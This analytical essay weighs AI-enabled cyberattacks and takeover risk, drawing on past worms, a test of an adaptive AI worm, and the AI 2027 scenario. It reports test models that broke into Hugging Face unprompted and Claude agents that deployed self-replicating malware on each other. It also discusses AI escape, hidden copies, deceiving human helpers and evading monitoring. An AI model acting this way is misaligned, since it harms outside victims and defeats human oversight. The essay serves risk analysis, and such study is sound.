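If its growth had not slowed, the worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and 20 seconds, but it needed up to ten minutes to reach 90 per cent of vulnerable machines because its own traffic overloaded the networks. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled its infections every 37 minutes. At that rate, it would have needed more than 11 hours to spread from one machine to the 359,000 it infected.

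Slammer appeared about six months after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it exploited. The worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but it clogged networks and knocked out database servers, which led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections. Many network operators began blocking its traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but saved hardly any machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all of those it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

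WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom, apparently to raise money for North Korea, and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Its makers had accidentally left in a kill switch, a condition that made the worm stop encrypting, and Marcus Hutchins triggered it after seven hours. MalwareTech estimates that the worm reached between 3 million and 16 million computers, so the switch may have spared more than nine in ten of them. Copies of WannaCry still circulate but no longer encrypt anything.

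NotPetya began a month later on the servers of a small Ukrainian software company. Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M* reports that it had reached 64 other countries by the end of the day. It destroyed 49,000 computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, according to Security Magazine, and recovery cost more than $300 million. The drug company Merck reported a loss of $870 million. Nobody found a kill switch that would stop NotPetya everywhere, but it spread mainly inside connected company networks and eventually ran out of networks to enter.

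Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the financial losses, because Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk, Mondelez and Reckitt together reported about $2.3 billion, more than a fifth of the $10 billion total. ESET was probably counting infected machines.

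The totals for WannaCry and NotPetya come from Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). They estimate that modest changes to the code could have raised the damage from either worm to around $100 billion. They distrust most of the figures circulating for older worms, including claims that two email worms from 2003 and 2004 cost more than $60 billion each, because nobody has explained how the figures were calculated.

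### What people still had to do

People built all four worms and deliberately released at least three of them. Hutchins suspects that WannaCry escaped before its makers were ready, because its code has flaws. The White House described NotPetya as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Says Russia to Blame for Last June’s NotPetya Cyber Attack* (2018).

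Almost all the human work came before the release. Halstead and Righetti think creating a worm like WannaCry took at least one person-year of state-level skill. A year of 2,000 working hours, spread over 230,000 encrypted machines, is about half a minute per machine. Even if the true figure were ten times as high, a shortage of people could not have slowed the worm after its release.

It could still limit how many worms get built. In the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, 13 of the 17 major worms appeared between 1999 and 2004, and individuals with modest skills apparently wrote many of them. ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks to write and infected some 50 million systems. Then email providers began filtering out malicious messages, and Microsoft made automatic updates the default for Windows XP, which raised the share of users with current software from 5 to 90 per cent. The only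 worms in the dataset after 2008 are WannaCry and NotPetya.

This decline is some of the best evidence that defenders use the time they have. But it took several years and many damaging worms, and it depended on a few large companies that could change millions of computers at once.

The two worms of 2017 appeared because somebody leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and both worms used them within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti call these "elite exploits", meaning that they work against widely used software, give an attacker extensive control and need no mistake by the victim. Halstead and Righetti conclude that developing such exploits is much harder than any other part of making a worm, and that many people would release a worm if they could.

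AI could therefore make worms more common even if the worms themselves contain no AI. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about a world in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual losses rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

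Only 21 people answered the first round and 17 the second, so these figures give little more than an order of magnitude. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but the respondents answered before Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They think an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, might already be enough. Given the usual lag of open-weight models, attackers could have had one by November 2026. None of the attacks that government agencies described that autumn was a worm on the scale of NotPetya.

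Some people who could use a worm may hold back because they can't control it. NotPetya's makers designed it to keep the damage within Ukraine, yet it also hit companies in Russia. The Conficker worm infected about 10 million systems from 2008 onwards, but its makers never used them for a major attack because they feared prosecution.

### What an AI agent could add

A company that had installed one patch was safe from WannaCry, because the worm could not look for another way in. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, Mogensen (2026) contrasts WannaCry with a worm that learns as it spreads.

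Being able to change methods makes many more machines vulnerable. Suppose a company has patched each of 20 common weaknesses on 95 per cent of its machines, and that the gaps are unrelated. A worm that exploits one weakness can infect 5 per cent of the machines. A worm that can exploit any of the 20 can infect 64 per cent, because:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm ran on an open-weight model published in 2025 that was far less capable than the best models of the time. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained administrator-level control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. In tests on three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, the worm used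 published information about those weaknesses and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

Only 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded. Most of the failed attempts took the right approach but used faulty code. Later copies of the worm tried the same machines again, and these retries made up for much of the unreliability, as they did in other simulated networks without defenders.

Every machine in the test had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm also did not try to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can spread unnoticed.

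### What still limits an AI worm

Language models are slow compared with ordinary malicious code. MalwareTech estimates that WannaCry could infect hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. In the test by Guan and colleagues, the worm grew from one machine to about 21 in a week. It took an average of 38 hours to double, about 16,000 times as long as Slammer. The comparison is rough, since the worm was running out of easy targets on a small network. But the test may also have overstated its speed, because all its copies shared a pool of processors that a real worm would have to find for itself.

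Human defenders have time to respond when a worm spreads slowly. Nobody could have responded to Slammer in time. But if a worm takes a day and a half to double, the food wholesaler's manager who answers the phone five hours late could still stop it, provided somebody has noticed it.

An AI worm also needs computing power. The model in the test required a powerful graphics processor, which most office computers and smart devices lack. In separate trials, the worm set up its model on a new machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts. A stronger model would be harder to move. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers it infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos to copy itself this way. Other specialists note that transferring hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

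Smaller models could loosen this limit. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, reports an October forecast that small models may be able to spread across vulnerable smart devices within months. The owners of these devices are the least likely to update them.

Attackers who use a company's hosted model need no processors of their own, but the company may notice them and cut them off. Anthropic cut off a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. No provider can cut off a worm that runs an open-weight model on its victims' machines, as Guan and colleagues point out, though the victims can still see it.

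Patching also works differently against a worm that can adapt. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that some outside experts were less alarmed by the result than the headline suggests. One reason for calm is that defenders don't have to protect every machine. A worm dies out if each copy produces fewer than one further copy on average. A simple estimate of that number is:

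*R* = *m* × *v* × *q*

where *m* is the number of machines a copy tries before someone removes it, *v* is the share of machines with a weakness it can exploit, and *q* is the chance that an attempt on such a machine produces a new copy. In the test, 44 per cent of attempts gained control and 88 per cent of those led to a new copy, so *q* was about 39 per cent. The table applies this to the company with 20 common weaknesses.

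| Worm and defences | *m* | *v* | *q* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worm, 95% of machines patched | 10 | 5% | 100% | 0.5 |
| AI worm, 95% patched against each weakness | 10 | 64% | 39% | 2.5 |
| The same, but each copy reaches only 3 machines | 3 | 64% | 39% | 0.7 |
| AI worm, 99% patched against each weakness | 10 | 18% | 39% | 0.7 |

The level of patching that stops the fixed worm does not stop the AI worm. The company can still stop it by patching more thoroughly, dividing its network or disconnecting infected machines sooner. *Compositional Threat Analysis* finds that these measures, along with cancelling stolen credentials, would interrupt the worm's spread. But a better model would raise *q*. If every attempt succeeded, *R* would be 1.9 with each copy limited to three machines, and the worm would spread again.

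### Agents that nobody told to attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any person intending them to.

OpenAI (2026) explains that its staff had given the models a test of hacking ability and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models then chose to attack Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. People set the goal, but nobody named the target or approved the steps, so the incident is close to an attack with no human direction on the four-level scale.

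OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Many reports, including Fatimah's (2026) *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, said they "went rogue", which suggests that they had abandoned the task for aims of their own. A victim can't easily tell a criminal's agent from one that has gone beyond the limits of a test. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its chief executive later said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

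An important reason to expect limited damage is that most people capable of serious harm don't want to cause it. The incident weakens that argument because it shows that an agent can attack without anyone wanting it to. How often this happens may depend mainly on how many agents are at work. If companies gave agents 100 million tasks a day, and one task in 10 million led an agent to attack an outsider, there would be ten attacks a day. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real rate.

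Models other than OpenAI's also reached real systems during tests. ReversingLabs cites an AISI report on 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. These cases happened during cyber tests, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave when doing ordinary office work.

In an Anthropic experiment closer to ordinary work, researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting instructions for rewriting a shared program. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents used self-replicating malware against each other. The researchers had designed the conflict and each agent ran on its own virtual machine, so the result shows that a routine task can lead to an attack, but not that it often does.

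The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence that AI models could keep an attack going against their developers' wishes. The models ran on OpenAI's computers and at its expense, whereas an agent acting independently would have to find its own processors and money. OpenAI could also switch the models off, and it later deactivated the research model that was the main driver of the intrusion.

Human oversight worked badly at OpenAI and better at Hugging Face, the victim. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in late June, but staff decided that the test did not have to stop. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before OpenAI identified itself as the source. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits its own AI tools with much of the detection and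 analysis. It found unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials but no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. A company with fewer specialists might have noticed the intrusion much later.

### How the five premises apply

The table compares worms and unintended attacks with attacks by agents under light direction, such as the ARTEX campaigns.

| Premise | Worm | Agents under light direction | Agents acting without human intent |
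|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks need people at decisive points | **Partly holds.** People build and release a worm, but it spreads without them | **Partly holds.** People choose targets and use the results, but may spend only minutes on each victim | **Mostly fails.** People set a task, but nobody chooses to attack |
| Attackers adopt new tools slowly | **Offers little protection.** One group can cause a worldwide outbreak | **Mostly fails.** Use spread within months in autumn 2026, though some agencies and gangs still lag | **Does not apply.** No attacker has to adopt anything, and wider lawful use creates more opportunities |
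| Tests overstate performance on real networks | **Holds for AI worms,** which researchers have tested only on undefended machines. Traditional worms have proved themselves in real outbreaks | **Partly holds.** Active defenders still make a difference, but many victims have none | **Mostly fails.** Models under test have broken into real companies |
| Serious damage takes more than an intrusion | **Fails for economic damage.** NotPetya cost about $10 billion. Holds better for machinery, which takes knowledge of the site | **Partly holds.** Thieves must still collect money and saboteurs must understand equipment, but a victim may shut itself down | **Holds so far.** Known cases had narrow goals and did limited harm, but fear of punishment would not restrain an agent |
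| Defenders use the time gained | **Partly holds.** Filters and automatic updates made worms rarer, but many victims of Slammer and WannaCry had not installed available patches | **Partly holds.** Known precautions stop most attacks, but many organisations have not taken them | **Partly holds.** Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but OpenAI had not acted on early warnings |

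## What a takeover would need beyond successful cyberattacks

NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage but did not give its makers control of any country. This difference between doing damage and gaining control is the best reason for the strongest conclusion people draw from the five premises, that no rapid takeover will follow. Hacking plays a smaller part than one might expect in the best-known account of how such a takeover might happen.

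### Cyber operations in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. AI takes over in only one of the story's two endings.

OpenBrain trains its models to write code and browse the web, which also makes them good at hacking. In January 2027 its safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 could, if it escaped, break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. It is unclear how well it would do in the following weeks. A month later China steals Agent-2 with the help of spies inside the company. The US president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China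 has cut its main site off from outside networks.

In *AI 2027*, the takeover involves very little hacking. By September a newer model, Agent-4, runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Its aims conflict with the company's, but it has no reason to escape while people keep giving it more responsibility. It designs a successor, Agent-5, which advises senior officials and lobbies the government. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup by December, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it stays helpful. In 2028 the armed forces deploy it, and investors pay for factories that are making a million robots a month by the end of the year. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree on a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

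December 2027 is probably the last month when the people in the story could have kept control. They lose it about three months after Agent-4 appears, although the physical takeover takes almost three years.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how likely OpenBrain's best model would be to succeed if it tried to take over its own servers or leave them.

| What the AI system achieves | Dec 2026 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
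|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unmonitored work on some of the company's computers, which people don't notice or can stop only by shutting them down | 1% | 30% | 80% |
| Controls a whole cluster, including its off switch, so that people have to intervene physically | Less than 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Copies itself to storage outside the site | Less than 1% | 4% | 30% |

Dean started from a poll of ten people at an online security workshop and adjusted the results by judgement, so the figures are rough. Dean also assumed the very fast progress in the story, but still estimated a 50 per cent chance that people could switch the computers off remotely at the end of 2027.

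### The forecast update of November 2026

For most of 2026, real progress was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. However, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change in August.

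The large change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. The figure fits a simple calculation:

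2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times, so the lead over the story is much less certain than "five months" suggests.

All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4 per cent. Such a large miss is reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to doubt that their models can date these events to within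 a year.

The update is about how soon AI could do research, not whether an AI system would seek control or could obtain it. It matters here because it shortens the time institutions might have to prepare.

### Five things an attacker would need

Someone who could break into any computer would still lack most of what it takes to run a country. The table lists what else a takeover needs and how Agent-5 gets it.

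| Need | What cyberattacks could supply | What could stand in the way | How Agent-5 gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting control of computers | Access, and copies on other machines | Owners disconnect machines, reinstall them or cut the power | OpenBrain lets it run the company's computers |
| Money | Stolen funds | Banks and exchanges block transfers | It designs profitable products, and investors provide trillions of dollars |
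| People who cooperate | Secrets for blackmail, false identities | People refuse, ask questions or inform the authorities | It gives good advice, trades favours and offers high salaries |
| Physical means | Control of some connected machinery | Staff switch to manual control, and few machines can do general work | Armed forces deploy it, and its factories build robots |
| Survival of the response | Hidden copies | Governments shut down data centres, make arrests or use force | Officials see nothing that calls for a response |

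Almost everything in the last column comes from people who think they are making a sensible decision. An AI system that relied on hacking would instead face the obstacles in the third column, many of which also limit ordinary criminals. A hostile AI system that needed billions for factories and wages would have even more trouble laundering money than a gang does.

An AI system can survive more easily than it can stay in control. If it hides 500 copies of itself and defenders have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one, at least one copy survives more than 99 per cent of the time. Copies of WannaCry also survive, but they no longer do much. A hidden copy of a powerful model needs expensive processors to do anything, and using them makes the copy easier to find.

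Large attacks also provoke countermeasures that small ones don't. A government might cut off a region's data centres to stop an attack on the state itself, though it wouldn't do so to stop a ransomware gang. In the story, the theft of Agent-2 brings military and intelligence staff into OpenBrain's security team, and officials later plan an emergency shutdown system for data centres. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander expects AI to frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism. If so, governments might start to respond while AI systems were still too weak to resist.

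Countermeasures protect against a takeover only if the people in charge recognise who is attempting it, and they might respond to the wrong opponent. After the theft, the US government in the story worries mostly about China. When evidence against Agent-4 emerges, the argument for keeping it in use is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) raises another objection, questioning the assumption that the leading AI system's abilities rapidly grow into "godlike economic and destructive powers". A lead matters less if banks, armies and power companies have defensive AI that is nearly as good, and the scenario puts OpenBrain's rivals only three to nine months behind at the start. The AI 2027 team replies that defensive AI is no help if it is also working against its owners, as the Chinese system does when it makes its deal with Agent-5. The team accepts that defence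 might be possible if only some AI systems were hostile.

A long list of needs is reassuring only if an AI system has to meet each of them separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, a system with a 50 per cent chance of meeting each of the five needs would meet all five only about 3 per cent of the time if the chances were independent. But Agent-5 meets all five by winning the trust of one company and one government. If that step had a 50 per cent chance of success and everything else followed from it, the chance of a takeover would also be 50 per cent.

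### Getting access without hacking

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people let it have. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that hospitals and courts adopt predictive software slowly. It mainly argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that individuals often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

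The reply identifies three groups whose adoption of AI matters most: AI companies, governments and armed forces. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so their account of slow diffusion doesn't address adoption by armed forces.

These figures, from mid-2025 or earlier, show that AI is widely used, but people can use AI without giving it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan, for example, can ignore the answer. An AI gains power when people stop checking its advice or let it act for them. In the story they do both, but only after an oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. The ending in which people keep control begins at the same meeting, so even in this account of a takeover, the outcome depends on a committee that could have decided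 differently.

AI Futures Project also doubts that monitoring and restricted access would contain a very capable system. Ordinary security measures rely on knowing which systems the defender can trust. Intelligence agencies can't be sure which of their own staff to trust, so they also try to make sure that staff are loyal. Dean estimates a 30 per cent chance of escape from even the best-protected data centre, partly because AI may have written most of the security code by then. The objection is strong if the system is both hostile and far more capable than whatever monitors it. AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability.

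An AI could also pay or deceive people instead of hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI's persuasive ability should stop at the human level. It adds that its own scenario, *AI 2027*, would still make sense if the AI Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, the officials who listen to Agent-5 believe that they are serving their own interests.

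An AI system without official backing would find helpers harder to keep. Suppose 50 people know what they are working for and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

An AI system attempting a takeover could make the people working for it think they worked for an ordinary company. This deception would be more useful for preparing the takeover than for defending it, because deceived workers would rent offices and assemble equipment but would have little reason to carry on when the police arrived.

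A few people using AI to seize power might not need to hide, because the head of an AI company or a government already has lawful access to computers, money and staff. In the story, the White House worries about OpenBrain's growing power and considers replacing its chief executive, but backs off when employees protest. Staff can restrain their leaders because the leaders need them, but by that point most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute much. If AI replaces the people whose refusal would stop a takeover, this restraint weakens. Evidence about how criminal gangs adopt hacking tools has almost no bearing on this danger.

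### If AI speeds up AI research

The deepest disagreement is about how long today's limits will last. AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a cycle of improving itself within two to ten years of its reply, and to become capable enough to overcome obstacles that now seem firm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to increase gradually. AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that exponential growth is gradual at every moment and can still be extremely fast.

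Dean expected the best models of December 2026 to succeed at half of the hacking tasks that take five experts five hours, or 25 hours of work. That looks realistic or even cautious, since by May Mythos Preview could usually complete AISI's test on an undefended corporate network, which would take one expert about 20 hours. But the workshop participants thought an AI system would need to handle tasks of about 3,000 hours to take over its own well-protected servers, 600 times as long as the five-hour tasks in Dean's forecast.

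If the length of feasible tasks doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a 600-fold increase would take about three and a half years, until mid-2030. In the story it takes ten months. The two measures differ, and the newest models have beaten AISI's trend, so the date is only a rough guide. The story is faster mostly because it assumes that AI greatly accelerates its own development. A 1.7-fold speed-up suggests that this may have begun, but it is far below the 50-fold speed-up that Agent-4 achieves.

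Faster research also meets new bottlenecks. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers. But they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for computers to run experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, and that society will not allow many more of these quickly. AI Futures Project replies that future AI may learn from far fewer examples, as teenagers do when they learn to drive in a few months. That is a good answer where learning is the slow part, but learning from fewer examples would do less to shorten the time needed to build a factory or replace a power transformer.

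A lack of robots might prevent a takeover in 2027 but not in 2030, after companies have built millions of them. However, a takeover that needs three years of construction also gives people three years to notice it. In the story, people instead trust the AI more with every week that passes without trouble, but this requires the AI to hide its aims for years. Agent-4 fails to hide its aims for more than a few weeks before an older model's tests expose problems, though OpenBrain continues anyway.

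### Sudden takeover and gradual damage

Civilisation could also suffer great harm without a takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or irreversible collapse. On the decisive route, one extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe. On the accumulative route, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse.

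Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040, in which no AI system needs a plan, loyal helpers or lasting control. AI has already eroded trust, destroyed jobs, destabilised markets and made household devices easy to attack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the economy, distrust makes it hard to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

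Damage builds up when attacks succeed faster than victims can recover, as with the backlog at the food wholesalers. The rise in attacks and the shortage of incident responders in autumn 2026 therefore make gradual damage more likely, but they are little evidence of whether an AI system could govern a country or survive an attempt to shut it down. A thousand extra ransomware attacks show that criminals have an inexpensive tool, but they don't test whether officials would trust an AI adviser with an army.

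A growing backlog is still far less severe than a collapse without recovery. Societies also repair themselves, as they did after the worms of the early 2000s. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. But COVID-19 is better evidence that harm can spread everywhere than that it can be irreversible. The attack that sets off the collapse is also much larger than any carried out so far. Sandworm's blackout in western Ukraine, for example, lasted only six hours.

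### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far. How strongly this counts against a takeover depends on whether the danger would come from today's systems or from more capable ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that today's systems are already dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, a 40 per cent chance that only much more capable ones will be, and a 40 per cent chance that none ever will. Suppose also that if today's systems were that dangerous, there would have been a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe by now.

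| Possibility | Before | After no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems are dangerous enough | 20% | 11% |
| Only much more capable systems will be | 40% | 44% |
| No system ever will be | 40% | 44% |

The absence of a catastrophe makes the first possibility less likely but doesn't favor either of the other two, because a quiet period was expected under both. AI Futures Project makes a similar point using an article from 3 March 2020, in which the economist Tyler Cowen described one group of people who extrapolated the early growth of COVID-19 and another who relied on the fact that very bad outcomes are rare. The second group turned out to be wrong, although past experience supported its view.

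The comparison with Covid is limited because in March 2020 people could count infections and knew that pandemics had happened before. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, and measurements of AI's abilities don't show how close one is. AI Futures Project also mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as an alarm that came to nothing. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a takeover, but people can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

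We can learn more from smaller failures than from the absence of a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face may have been an early warning, although OpenAI had not acted on the alert that came before it.
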